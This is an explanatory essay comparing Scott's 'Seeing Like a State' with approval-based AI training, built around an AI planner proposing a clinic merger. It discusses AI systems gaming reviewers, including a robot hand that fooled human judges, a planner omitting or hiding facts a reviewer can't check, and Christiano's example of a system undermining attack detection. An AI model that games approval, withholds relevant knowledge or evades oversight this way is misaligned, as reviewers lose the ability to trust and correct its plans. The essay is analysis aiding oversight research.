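# How the need for human approval shapes the plans AI systems write

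## State simplification and the training of AI planners

An AI planner takes a goal and writes out steps for reaching it. Most current planners run on a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then train further to give useful answers. In many settings, a person called the reviewer reads the plan before it is carried out and accepts it, changes it or sends it back. The reviewer sees a plan description, the text and figures on the screen, which may leave out some of the plan's later effects.

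Developers also use judgements like these to train planners. They collect approvals from people, or simulate them with another model, and adjust the planner until its plans earn more approval. This may improve the plans, but it may also favour whatever is easy to describe and score, and neglect practical knowledge and side effects that are hard to write down. The political scientist James C. Scott raised a similar worry about government planning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), arguing that officials damaged forests, farms and cities by remaking them into forms that were easy to measure and administer. Whether training for approval has a comparable effect on AI systems' plans is an open question.

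### Legibility in Scott's sense

Scott began by asking why officials so often treat nomads, herders and other mobile people as a nuisance. He noticed that attempts to settle them were meant to arrange the population so that officials could tax it, conscript from it and prevent revolt. He called the quality officials wanted legibility, meaning how easily a distant authority can record, measure and administer something. Permanent surnames and population registers make people more legible, and standard weights and land surveys do the same for harvests and fields.

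Scott uses the beehive as an example. In old straw hives, the comb was arranged differently in every colony, and the beekeeper often had to destroy the bees to get the honey. The modern hive keeps the queen and her brood below and the honey above, in removable frames, so the keeper can inspect the colony, weigh what it has produced and leave enough for the winter. This is better for the bees too. Scott thinks that a good deal of state simplification (recording only the features of a society or landscape that serve an administrative purpose) is useful in the same way, and he credits it with making public-health measures and poor relief possible.

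Such records leave things out on purpose. In 1785 the Austrian government chose to tax land on its gross income rather than its net income. It accepted some loss of accuracy and fairness because a clerk could calculate gross income by multiplying average crop by area and average price. Scott also claims that a record backed by state power can change the thing it records. Before the first full land surveys, some land was open to everyone and belonged to nobody. The survey map had to assign every parcel to an owner, so the open land generally became state property.

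### The German forest

Scott's model case is scientific forestry, which developed mostly in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Royal officials had already reduced the forest to something like a single number, the yearly revenue from its timber. They left out the leaves villagers fed to cattle, the bark villagers used for medicine and tanning, the fruit, the kindling, and most of the grazing and gathering.

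Foresters managed the yield crudely. They divided a forest into as many equal plots as there were years in the growth cycle and cut one plot a year. Because the maps were poor and the valuable large trees were unevenly distributed, equal plots gave unequal revenue. Officials were also starting to fear a wood shortage, and with it mass poaching by peasants in search of fuel.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt to measure forests more exactly. He picked a sample plot to represent the forest and sent assistants through it side by side to tag every tree with a nail, using a different colour for each of five size classes. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so the nails left over showed how many trees were in each class, and foresters could scale that count up to estimate the timber and revenue of the whole forest. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone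 to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each class contained. They checked the results against real trees, for example by putting the wood in a barrel of known volume and measuring how much water it took to fill the rest. With tables of standard trees by size and age, and some field tests, a forester could closely estimate the stock, growth and yield of a forest.

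Apart from the nails, none of this affected the trees until foresters began to grow the forest that the tables described. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted whole tracts at the same time in straight rows. The resulting forests were full of trees that resembled the Normalbaum, which had started as a calculating device.

Scott gives several reasons why this appealed to the people in charge. Crews with little training could work a uniform forest by following a few written rules. Merchants liked logs of the same size. Experiments with fertiliser became simpler because so much else stayed constant. Neatness itself also became a sign of good management. Superiors inspected a forest much as an officer inspects troops, and a guard whose section looked untidy was in trouble. In the extreme case, the chief forester would not need to see the forest,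 since he could read it from his tables and maps.

Foresters also had a financial reason to plant a single species. They first planted Norway spruce, a hardy and fast-growing tree, to restore worn-out mixed forests, and the first crop was so profitable that few of them went back to mixed planting. The forest that was easiest to count was also the most lucrative for about a lifetime, so we can't really separate the desire for easy counting from the desire for profit in this history.

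The first rotation (one full cycle of planting and felling, which could take eighty years) succeeded by the foresters' own measure. It reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply, raised the return on the land and shortened the time to harvest. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines, but the foresters' accounts had never included these. Scott writes that the second rotation of conifers grew badly, and he relies on the forester Richard Plochmann to explain why. Spruce has shallow roots, which in the first generation could follow the deep channels left by the old broadleaved trees and feed on the mild humus those trees had built up. By the second generation the soil had compacted and the roots stayed near the surface. Spruce litter also rots slowly, so it formed a raw, acidic humus that leached the soil and killed much of the life in it. Plochmann put the loss of production at 20 to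 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

Stands of trees of the same species and age were also more vulnerable to storms and specialised pests. German foresters recognised many of these problems early and tried to fix them by hanging nesting boxes to replace hollow trees, raising ant colonies and reintroducing spiders, but they kept planting a single species of conifer.

### How the forestry claims hold up

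The 20 to 30 percent figure is less certain than its place in the story suggests. Scott took it from a 1968 publication by Plochmann, through a later book by Chris Maser, though he says he confirmed the general pattern with a silviculture specialist at Yale. Foresters who looked for the effect have had trouble finding it on a large scale. Evans, who reviewed the question for the World Forestry Congress in 1978 and again in 1990, notes that few cases of widespread yield decline have been demonstrated, apart from dieback caused by pollution and disease. One of his three main examples is Saxony, where a 1923 report described significant areas of second- and third-rotation spruce as growing poorly and looking unhealthy. But a review from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concludes that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem, and that European forests at the time of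 the review were generally growing faster than 50 years earlier.

Neither finding fully rules out harm from planting pure spruce. Hard data on successive rotations are scarce (FAO counts only four major studies), and a general rise in growth could hide a loss on particular soils. FAO also lists a significant second-rotation decline in radiata pine in Australia and New Zealand, so such declines do occur. It is probably fair to conclude that second-rotation spruce did badly enough on some sites to start decades of research, and that a loss of a fifth or more across Germany remains unproven. The damage to peasants doesn't depend on the yield figure.

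Scott's use of the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, needs a bigger correction. He presents it as a new term that entered German to describe the worst cases of this decline. The Munich botanist Otto Kandler traces it instead to the early 1980s, when several researchers claimed that all tree species had been in large-scale decline since the late 1970s. But the word is older than that. Writers had used it by 1922 about forests in Switzerland, and by 1930 about damage from mining and smoke in the Ruhr. It gained the meaning most Germans know in the 1980s, when the chief suspect was air pollution. Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) blamed acid rain. *Umweltpolitik und Unsicherheit* (von Detten, 2010) reconstructs a diagnosis in which pollutants from industry and traffic were also central. The supposed victims included nearly every native species, broadleaved trees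 among them, which fits badly with a disease of spruce plantations. The predicted mass death never came, and forest scientists still disagree about whether clean-air laws prevented it or the danger had been smaller than they feared.

Scott could have added that the alarm over the forest's health itself depended on a Normalbaum. Surveyors in the 1980s judged a tree's health mainly by how thin its crown was, which any walker could see from the path. They compared it with an ideal tree in full leaf, but von Detten points out that such a tree hardly exists. Crown density varies with age, weather, site and genetics, so there was no agreed line between a sick tree and a normal one.

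### Metis, and the four conditions for disaster

Scott attributes the failure of plans partly to bad measurement and partly to ignoring or suppressing *metis*, his term, taken from classical Greek, for practical knowledge that people can gain only through experience. His best illustration is the work-to-rule strike. Workers can stop a factory without walking out by following the rule book to the letter, because production depends on many improvisations and informal habits that nobody has written down, or could. The formal plan depends on these habits but cannot create them. A planner who ignores them gets a worse result than expected, and one who suppresses them may end up without a working factory, farm or city.

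Scott tries not to be sentimental about local knowledge, which he says often goes together with domination, monopoly and exclusion. He claims only that formal schemes don't work without some of the practical knowledge their designers tend to dismiss.

Nor does he think that simplification leads to catastrophe by itself. For that he requires four things together:

1. an administrative ordering of nature and society, of the kind that the surveys and forest tables supplied;
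2. what he calls high modernism, an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines, often with a taste for things that look orderly from above;
3. an authoritarian state with the power and the will to force the design through;
4. a civil society too weak to resist, usually after war, revolution or economic collapse, or under colonial rule.

The first gives planners the capacity, the second the desire and the third the means, while the fourth removes the people who would have stopped them. Scott has in mind Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced villages of Tanzania. Where planners with the same ideas had to negotiate with organised citizens, he thinks the result could even be useful reform. The forest is not on his list of disasters. He calls it a parable, and it mostly illustrates the first condition. (Critics have disputed both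 his choice of cases and his account of why the schemes failed.)

One of Scott's endnotes bears on approval more directly than the parable does. German foresters had never all agreed on pure stands. Karl Geyer argued for mixed forest and natural regeneration, and warnings about disease and exhausted soil were circulating by the 1880s. In 1868 Dietrich Brandes, the German who ran the forests of colonial India, proposed community forests alongside the state's production forests. British administrators vetoed the community forests and kept the production forests, without having to change Brandes's mind. Scott infers that officials tended to select the elements of a mixed tradition that suited legibility, management and revenue.

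### How a language model becomes a planner

After its first round of training, a language model can write something that looks like a plan, because its training text includes many proposals, protocols and project schedules. But it has no particular tendency to write a good plan when asked. Developers add that tendency later, and one of the main ways they do so is by training the model on human preferences.

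The procedure goes roughly like this. The model produces two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring A depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

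If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher it is about 73 percent, and two points higher about 88 percent. Developers look for the scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. They then adjust the language model so that its average score goes up, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with:

objective = average r − β × drift

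Here β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training a model to maximize the score tends to produce odd outputs that the reward model rates highly but people don't.

In one common version of this last step, the model writes several answers to the same request. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely in future and those that score below it less likely. If plans with a budget table score slightly higher than plans without one, budget tables will become more common, whether or not anyone meant to encourage them. This is selection pressure. It makes the comparison with Brandes's veto closer, but its effect is somewhat worse because training changes what the model will propose next time, while the British administrators rejected part of one proposal.

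In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated figure to do a backflip, a goal that is awkward to specify in code. In a well-known failure from the same line of work, a simulated robot hand that should have grasped an object instead hovered between the object and the camera. This looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips.

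A single comparison between two ten-page plans gives developers very little information about what was good or bad in either, so they also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria with points attached. For example, a rubric for a plan to move a clinic's appointments online might give 3 points for a budget, 3 for a list of risks, 2 for a timetable and 2 for naming someone responsible for each task. A plan would get no points for explaining that the receptionists know which elderly patients will miss their appointments if nobody phones them, unless the grader counted that as a risk.

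The grader is often a model as well. Training can require far more scores than a team of experts could supply at a reasonable price, so developers give a language model the request, the plan and the rubric, and have it return a score. A reward model also stands in for people, but developers fit it to past human choices, whereas a rubric grader applies written criteria. Both normally work from the text of the plan, with no information about how things turned out at the clinic.

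Much AI training doesn't depend on a reviewer's approval. Developers can run software that a model writes against tests, and they can often check its answers to mathematics problems automatically. The reward then comes from the result, although tests can be incomplete. Approval matters most where results are slow, expensive or hard to attribute, as they often are with plans for organisations and public services.

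People already routinely approve plans drafted by AI, mostly on a smaller scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a plan mode in which the model reads the existing code and proposes changes, then starts editing only after the user accepts. Google's Gemini Deep Research shows the user a research plan to revise or approve before it starts searching. In both cases, the user approves the plan while using the product. A developer could also train a model on records of these decisions, but an "accept" button isn't evidence that any developer does.

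### Two senses of legibility

Scott writes about legibility to officials who want to administer a population or a forest. AI researchers use the word differently, calling an output legible when a person or a weaker model can easily check it for mistakes.

Something can be legible in one sense without being legible in the other. A mathematical proof that justifies every line is highly legible in the AI sense, but it contains nothing to administer. The Austrian tax on gross income was legible in Scott's sense because officials had stopped trying to work out each farmer's real income. The difference is easier to miss in plans. The clinic's plan might have a date, a cost and a named person beside every task, so that a manager could track it from another city, which is what Scott meant. But the manager still couldn't tell from those details whether patients would turn up. The plan would also have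 to state, for instance, that it assumes four patients in five will book online, and where that number came from, so that somebody could check by ringing a few dozen patients. A reviewer with twenty plans to read in a morning may well give credit for the neat table and never notice that the assumption is missing.

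## The argument that approval favours describable plans

Suppose a health authority runs three small clinics in one town and asks an AI planner how to save money without harming patients. Together, the clinics handle 60,000 visits a year and cost £4.8 million a year to run. The planner proposes merging all three into the largest building, with a single reception desk. It estimates that this would cut the cost per visit from £80 to £68 and the average wait for an appointment from nine days to six.

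The merger would have other effects that are harder to put in a table. The receptionist at one clinic knows which patients play down their symptoms on the phone. The smallest building has rooms that are usually empty, which the town could use to isolate infectious patients in an epidemic. When the doctors are worried about somebody's heart, they ring a particular specialist who will see the patient that week.

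The planner could have written a different plan that would keep the smallest building in reserve for £180,000 a year and leave the reception staff with the patients they know. The reserve adds £3 to the cost of each visit, and separate desks can't share out a queue as well as one desk, so this plan comes out at £71 a visit and seven days. It may well be the better plan. Training for approval may make the planner less likely to propose it, even if the planner has everything it needs to identify the advantages.

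### Five premises

The argument goes like this:

1. Reviewers score a description of a plan and not its outcome.
2. Some consequences cost less to describe and check than others.
3. Training moves the planner towards whatever raises the score.
4. Consequences that are easy to describe compete with the others for money, effort or space.
5. What the planner knows has no influence on the plan unless the score rewards it.

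If all five are true, the planner will drift towards the full merger. But people can reasonably dispute each one, and the last is too strong as stated.

### Descriptions, outcomes and checking

Developers could try to escape the first premise by scoring a plan's actual results. "The Era of Experience" proposes a version of this. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a passage from it in which an AI helping a user get fitter is rewarded according to heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and one helping a user learn Spanish is rewarded according to exam results. The user's satisfaction then helps to adjust how such measures are combined. This would catch a planner that promised a six-day wait and delivered a ten-day one. It wouldn't help much with the receptionist's knowledge, because the reward would still depend on outcomes that somebody can measure.

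Waiting for results is also slow, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop training on human preferences, has argued that nobody can train a system on effects that take forty years to arrive. He thinks the reward for those effects has to come from what the reviewer expects to happen, which in some sense limits the planner to the reviewer's foresight. Reviewers could watch the short-term effects before giving a score, but a town can merge its clinics only once, so they would still have to guess how the other plan would have gone.

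The second premise is easier to defend if it concerns what reviewers can check rather than what a planner can describe. Language models are very good at describing things, although some of what experienced staff know is hard to put into words at all. A planner can write "Closing the smallest building removes eleven rooms we could use in an epidemic" if it knows this. A reviewer can compare £68 with last year's accounts, but would need an epidemiologist to estimate what the rooms are worth, and might not find out until an epidemic happened. If reviewers gave credit for such claims without checking them, planners would soon have reason to include one in every plan.

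Checking can be hard even for a reviewer who is smarter than the planner. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a system that solves a Sudoku and hands over only part of its solution. The overseer wants to reward partial solutions that can be completed. It can solve Sudokus too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match the squares the system filled in, so it can't tell whether those squares are right. A comment on the page points out that the system can settle this by showing the rest of its solution.

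In the page's other main example, which has no such solution, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden message. Anyone who finds a message can prove it exists, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. A reviewer of the merger has a similar problem with the claim that it loses nothing important. The comment adds that realistic cases have many arguments on both sides, and that the difficulty is getting the system to produce the negative ones.

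### Training, trade-offs and unused knowledge

Nearly all reviewers are short of time and find a cost per visit easier to check than a habit of referral. That shared preference adds up over thousands of comparisons, so training can push planners in one direction even though reviewers disagree about other things. One reviewer has worked through an epidemic and likes spare rooms, while another hates waste, but these personal tastes probably cancel out. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar point about society as a whole, arguing that millions of systems with different simple goals would probably mostly cancel each other out.

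The planner may also learn something better than the scores. A record of past approvals fits at least two patterns: what reviewers approve, and what they would approve if they knew everything the planner knows. The patterns agree where the reviewers judged well, so the planner could learn either one, depending on details of the model and its training. But where reviewers overlook something, the patterns differ, and the scores support the first. Developers can protect a model against random mistakes in its training data, for example by training several models on different portions of the data and dropping any plan that one of them rates badly. This helps much less when all the reviewers have overlooked the same thing.

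The fourth premise is sometimes false. If the three clinics are badly run, a planner can cut both the cost and the wait and still have money for the spare building. Ngo points out that Google optimises its search engine mainly for things it can easily measure, yet people have much better access to information than they did before it existed. He also expects AI to make the world rich enough that institutions can afford a lot of inefficiency.

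But easy gains run out, and after that a higher score usually requires giving up something else (formal results on proxies address the exact conditions). Spare capacity is likely to be cut early, because an empty room adds cost without adding visits. Keeping the referral habits may cost almost nothing, provided that the same doctors move to the new building. The main reason to leave them out of the plan is that a paragraph about phone calls to a heart specialist takes space from something the reviewer could check.

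The fifth premise needs weakening. Before any approval training, the model read a great deal by doctors, nurses and historians of epidemics, and it may suggest spare rooms simply because sensible health plans often include them. The penalty for drift keeps the planner near these habits. If developers measure drift in the usual way (by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same outputs) and training reaches its optimum, then for any two plans

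new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

with β as before. Suppose the model would originally have chosen the plan with the reserve building four times out of five, so the odds were 4 to 1, and suppose this plan scores one point lower than the full merger. With β = 1, the planner still chooses it about 60 percent of the time. With β = 0.5 the figure is 35 percent, and with β = 0.1 it is less than once in 5,000.

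So what the model already knew influences the plan even without any reward, but the influence shrinks as developers train harder for approval. It is safer to say that approval training doesn't strengthen this influence, and weakens it wherever it lowers the plan's score. The argument still works as a claim about degree.

### "What we can measure"

Much of this argument comes from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay about how AI might go wrong without any sudden takeover. In its first part, he argues that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow-rolling catastrophe. At present, people steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. He expects this to lose influence to methods that pursue measurable goals by trial and error. Police forces might end up creating a false sense of security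 and suppressing complaints, and investors who want to do good might be surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have.

Christiano wrote a comment under the essay that fits the clinics more closely. He thinks developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people by training them to do things that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He also thinks the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that people would have to understand complicated facts about the situation to see the problem. In the town, the equivalent of the videos would be shorter queues and lower bills.

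His median expectation in the same discussion was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he isn't predicting this. Carl Shulman replied that the halfway situation seemed unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage from things like click-maximising on Facebook.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by grue_slinky, states the claim more precisely. Easy-to-measure goals have always been easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, but Christiano's argument holds only if the gap is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. grue_slinky raises three objections, starting with historical precedent, but doesn't present any of them as decisive.

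A management consultant who wants the clinics' contract also writes for approval, and may also leave out the receptionist. Finding a gap in the planner's proposal therefore isn't enough to show that approval training makes things worse, since the consultant's proposal might have the same gap. Training applies the pressure for approval over many thousands of plans, which no consultant goes through, but a consultant may spend a morning at the reception desk. Experiments are needed to find out how the two compare.

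Ngo was more sceptical, and thought Christiano had made an exceptional claim with only half a blog post to support it. He argued that powerful technology usually does people more good than harm, and that they tend to stop the uses that hurt them. He also saw a tension in the idea, because a system that pursues a measurable goal to an extreme while creative people resist has to understand many things that nobody measures. A system that general should also be easier to train on vague goals, since people manage to follow vague instructions. Ngo later noted that he seemed to have misread Christiano as talking about competitive pressure to use narrow systems, and that he no longer fully endorsed this part of his critique.

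As for his point about vague goals, the argument doesn't depend on the planner being unable to understand them. If the health authority asks for a merger that "keeps what works now", a capable planner will understand the request. But somebody then has to judge whether the plan does keep what works, and if a hurried reviewer judges that from the text, the planner's better understanding doesn't help much.

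Ngo's expectation that people will correct harmful systems also has some support. YouTube's recommendation algorithm began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. But people who click on clickbait can at least see it, whereas after the merger, nobody would receive a complaint that a doctor no longer phones a specialist.

### Informed oversight

A reviewer can score a plan properly only with all the information the planner has about how good it is. Christiano calls the problem of ensuring the reviewer has this information "informed oversight". In one of his early examples, people train a system to produce original art. The reviewer likes a painting but cannot tell that the system copied it from a work it had memorised.

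On Arbital's account, a fallible reviewer is enough if the score is an efficient estimate of the plan's real value relative to the planner, which roughly means that the planner can't predict where the score is wrong. Christiano has given a similar condition, that the planner shouldn't be able to tell which of two plans with the same expected score the reviewer would really prefer. Suppose there are two versions of the full merger, both at £68 and six days, only one of which keeps the arrangement with the heart specialist. If the description leaves out the arrangement, the two versions get the same score. The planner can tell which one the reviewer would prefer, but nothing in the training makes it choose that one.

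In an online discussion, a reader suggested to Christiano that the reviewer could give a low score to anything they don't understand. The reader conceded that this would limit the system to the reviewer's level, but said developers could raise that level later by giving the reviewer AI assistance. Christiano answered with the case of an action, X, that works for reasons that are hard to discover. A reviewer who insists on reasons will never allow X. By the time the assistance is good enough to explain X, the system will be capable of a more sophisticated action, Y, that the reviewer can't yet understand.

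The reader then asked why the reviewer couldn't look at the record and see that X works. Christiano replied that this brings the original problem back, because the system may know that the result only looked good. He wasn't sure what it would mean to accept only actions that people understand, since any action has many consequences they understand and many they don't.

The reader had also suggested asking the system for an explanation, but Christiano thought this would help only partly. Sometimes the reviewer needs to be told why an action is bad, and a system learns some complicated regularities in its training data that a hint won't reveal. He also wrote that if reviewers give no credit for good consequences that only the system can foresee, the system has no incentive to use its extra understanding to bring them about.

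The reader still found the problem less clear than others in the field and asked for an example. Suppose the planner for the clinics has learned from the records of several hundred mergers that patients with chronic illnesses tend to stop coming in the second year after the reception desks combine, but it can't explain why. A strict reviewer gives no credit for this, so the planner gains nothing by acting on it. A trusting reviewer gives credit, but would also credit a false pattern that sounded just as plausible. Christiano describes the same choice using an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things AI could do for them.

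Rewarding the system for explaining itself may strengthen the pull towards describable plans. Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding a system for the reviewer's opinion of its action plus the amount of information in its explanation. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that these can conflict. When a good explanation would lower the reviewer's opinion, the system will tend either to choose actions that "can be explained well, but are not necessarily good", or to choose actions that look good and withhold the explanation. A comment on the Arbital page warns of a related effect, in which a system that chooses both the action and the explanation will favour actions that give it a lot to explain. Such a system might choose a merger in twelve stages over a simple one.

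Saunders suggests letting the reviewer remember earlier explanations and rewarding only new information. A bad action that looked good would earn a reward once, but after reading the explanation the reviewer would rate it lower the next time. He admits that this makes training harder, since each type of explanation is rewarded only once, and that a system may be able to carry out a trick some time before it can explain it. The method also fails where an explanation doesn't apply to other cases. This is probably true of most of what the receptionist could explain, because her knowledge is about particular patients.

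### Three kinds of loss

Discussions of approval often treat several different losses as one. In the mildest, only the description loses something. The planner keeps the reserve building but leaves out the reason for it, because a sentence about epidemics takes up space without making approval more likely. The first three premises are enough for this to happen. Since the plan itself doesn't change, the argument needs no trade-off between goods and no assumption about how the planner's knowledge affects its choices. The omission can still do damage, because other people have to carry out the plan. A new manager who finds an empty building with no stated purpose may rent it out.

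Alternatively, the plan may change, with the planner giving up the reserve building because the version without it is easier to defend. This is the loss that resembles Scott's forest, and it requires all five premises, with the fifth in its weaker form. The planner can keep the building without lowering its score if the goods don't compete, and it will keep the building despite a lower score if the model's earlier habits are strong enough.

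The five premises don't establish that the planner would lose the connection between empty rooms and epidemics altogether, rather than just stop using it in this kind of plan. That would require a further assumption, that approval training erases knowledge that earns no reward. The drift penalty and the model's use of its knowledge about epidemics in many other tasks are both reasons to doubt this assumption.

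A reviewer who suspects that something is missing can recover an omitted reason by asking why the building is there. But if the planner dropped the building itself, the plan contains nothing to ask about, so the reviewer has to ask which alternatives the planner passed over, or what the town would do in an epidemic. Neither question will help if the planner has lost the relevant knowledge.

### Deception, flattery and summaries

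None of this requires the planner to mislead anyone. Christiano describes a worse case, in which a system guards a computer network and is rewarded when its owner sees no sign of an attack. The system searches for actions after which the owner will conclude that there was no attack, and one such action is to undermine whatever would have detected one. A deceptive clinic planner would find that the reserve building was worth keeping and hide this to get the full merger approved.

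Selection pressure can produce the same merger without any such intent, if versions that leave out the building score higher. One commenter on Christiano's work described the general case, in which a line of thought that is not aimed at fooling the reviewer may happen to trigger a flaw in the reviewer's judgement, and training keeps it because it scores well. Someone searching the planner's reasoning for bad intentions would then find none.

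Flattery means fitting the answer to what a particular reader already believes or hopes. It should therefore change with the reader's opinions. If the planner recommends the full merger to an official who likes big modern buildings and the reserve to one who grew up near the smallest clinic, that is flattery. The pull towards checkable plans should be about the same for both officials, provided they know equally much about health services. (An epidemiologist can check a claim about spare rooms more cheaply than an accountant can, so a test that changed the reader's expertise as well would mix up the two effects.)

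Honest compression is harder to distinguish from a change in the plan itself, because every summary leaves something out, and a good one leaves out whatever matters least to the decision. One test is to give the planner ten pages instead of one. If it recommends the same merger and adds its reasons, it was only summarising. If it includes the reserve building now that it has space to defend it, the page limit was affecting the plan as well as the text.

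## How far the comparison with states holds

Between 1973 and 1976, the government of Tanzania moved about five million farmers and their families into new villages. It expected this to make it easier to provide schools and clean water and to collect taxes. Scott counts the project among the main disasters in his book. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), a review of that book, the economist Brad DeLong summarises what went wrong. Officials moved people to poor soils, or to houses beside all-weather roads where the land didn't suit their crops. Farmers now lived too far from their fields to keep pests off, and crowding encouraged cholera and cattle diseases.

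Each part of that story has a counterpart in the plan to merge three clinics.

| Part | Tanzania's villages | The clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Territory, or world | The countryside and its soils | The town and its health services |
| Local or affected people | Farmers and herders | Patients, receptionists and doctors |
| Planner | Officials in the capital | The AI system |
| Map, or plan description | The design for the new villages | A few pages giving £68 a visit and a six-day wait |
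| Authority, or reviewer | The government | Whoever approves plans at the health authority |

In both cases, someone with power acts on a simplified document, and the action changes what the document describes. But in Tanzania the planner and the authority belonged to the same government. The AI planner is separate from its reviewer, and developers have trained the planner to satisfy the reviewer.

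### Who is ignorant

Scott's officials didn't know which soils suited which crops, but the farmers did. An AI planner, however, may have read more about epidemics and hospital queues than anyone at the health authority, and the reviewer is often the one who lacks the knowledge.

Scott's original problem remains, because the receptionist still knows things about her patients that haven't reached the planner or the reviewer. The health authority could reduce it by collecting her knowledge and giving it to the planner. This wouldn't help with information the planner already has but leaves out because the reviewer can't check it.

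A subordinate who reports to a superior is a closer parallel. A county official knows roughly how much grain the county grew, but the ministry doesn't, and it uses the official's report to decide whether to promote him. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) distinguishes how a state collects information, which makes a population legible to some degree, from how the bureaucracy then distorts that information as it passes it upwards. Approval training looks more like this distortion than like the collecting that Scott mainly wrote about.

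### Harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and collectivise its farms at great speed. He promoted enthusiasts and attacked cautious colleagues, and several local leaders lost their posts. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how this affected harvest reports. On 8 June, officials of a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes a hectare. By late September, Qinghai had claimed 64 tonnes. The record for rice rose from about 25 tonnes a hectare in July to about 450 in September, far more than any field can produce.

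Fan and colleagues give figures for 22 provinces, all of which exaggerated their 1958 harvest. Jilin overstated its harvest by 13 percent and Shandong by 308 percent, with Shandong reporting 50 million tonnes when it had grown about 12 million.

In November the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, marked these numbers down and put the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, guaranteeing at least 375 million. A later recalculation gave 200 million, so even his minimum was nearly twice the real harvest. Leaders worried about what to do with the expected surplus, and at Mao's suggestion the country cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Output fell by 15 percent that year, while the state took 10 to 15 percent more grain from farmers than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate that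 the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Estimates for the whole famine run from 16 to 30 million deaths.

To work out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues looked at what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. The central government decided how much each province had to send away. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remainder to sell back to villages that were short of food. If officials at either level knew where the famine was worst, their decisions should have followed its severity. Fan and colleagues measured severity in four ways, including excess deaths and the number of survivors born in each year.

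Provinces with worse famine sold more grain back to the countryside in both 1959 and 1960. The central government didn't start taking less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961, although it had reduced its demands on flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956. So provincial officials seem to have known about the famine and acted on this knowledge where they could do so without reporting it. The head of the National Bureau of Statistics, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever would please their provincial leaders, and to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later. A planner that connects empty rooms with epidemics but proposes the full merger would be in a similar position, because it would have the relevant knowledge but leave it out of the document that gets approved.

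### Did Beijing know?

The evidence about the provinces is better than the evidence about the centre. Fan and colleagues infer from Beijing's inaction that it didn't know, which assumes that Mao would have acted if he had known. The historian Frank Dikötter rejects this assumption in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writing that Mao received many reports from the countryside, some handwritten, knew about the horror and pushed for more grain anyway. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) also concludes from state archives that the failure of the Leap was soon evident and that people purposefully ignored it. If they are right, more honest reports would have made less difference, because Mao didn't want what the reports would have recommended.

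Inflexible planning could also explain the famine, even without lies or indifference. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* estimates that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed for subsistence, and finds that regions producing more food per person had higher death rates. It argues that this pattern fits a planned economy that can't easily collect new information or respond to it. Fan and colleagues reply that the system had responded to the floods a few years earlier.

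None of this changes the fact that officials exaggerated their reports, which is what the comparison mainly depends on. But grain is easy to weigh, so it is an odd example for an argument about things that are hard to measure. The case shows that the need to please a superior can ruin even an easy measurement. The clinic planner's fault would be milder, because its £68 figure may be accurate and the problem is what it gave up to reach it. The officials also knew they were lying and did so to protect their careers, whereas selection pressure can favour an incomplete plan without any such motive.

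Fan and colleagues also compare their findings with a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which a worker shades his reports towards what his boss already believes. A rational boss allows for this, so her decisions aren't biased on average, but the lost information doesn't come back. A reviewer at the health authority might learn that planners tend to overlook the costs of mergers and mark every merger down by £5 a visit. This could be right on average, and she still wouldn't know which merger was about to break the arrangement with the heart specialist. (Mao's government did worse than the boss in the model, because its discount was also much too small.)

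### What a reviewer could do differently

Scott's officials simplified partly because their clerks couldn't handle anything more complicated. An AI system can read every complaint, rota and referral letter from the three clinics with little effort. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), imagine combining the papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. They think language models can do much to solve the old problem that large organisations can't find or use much of the information they hold.

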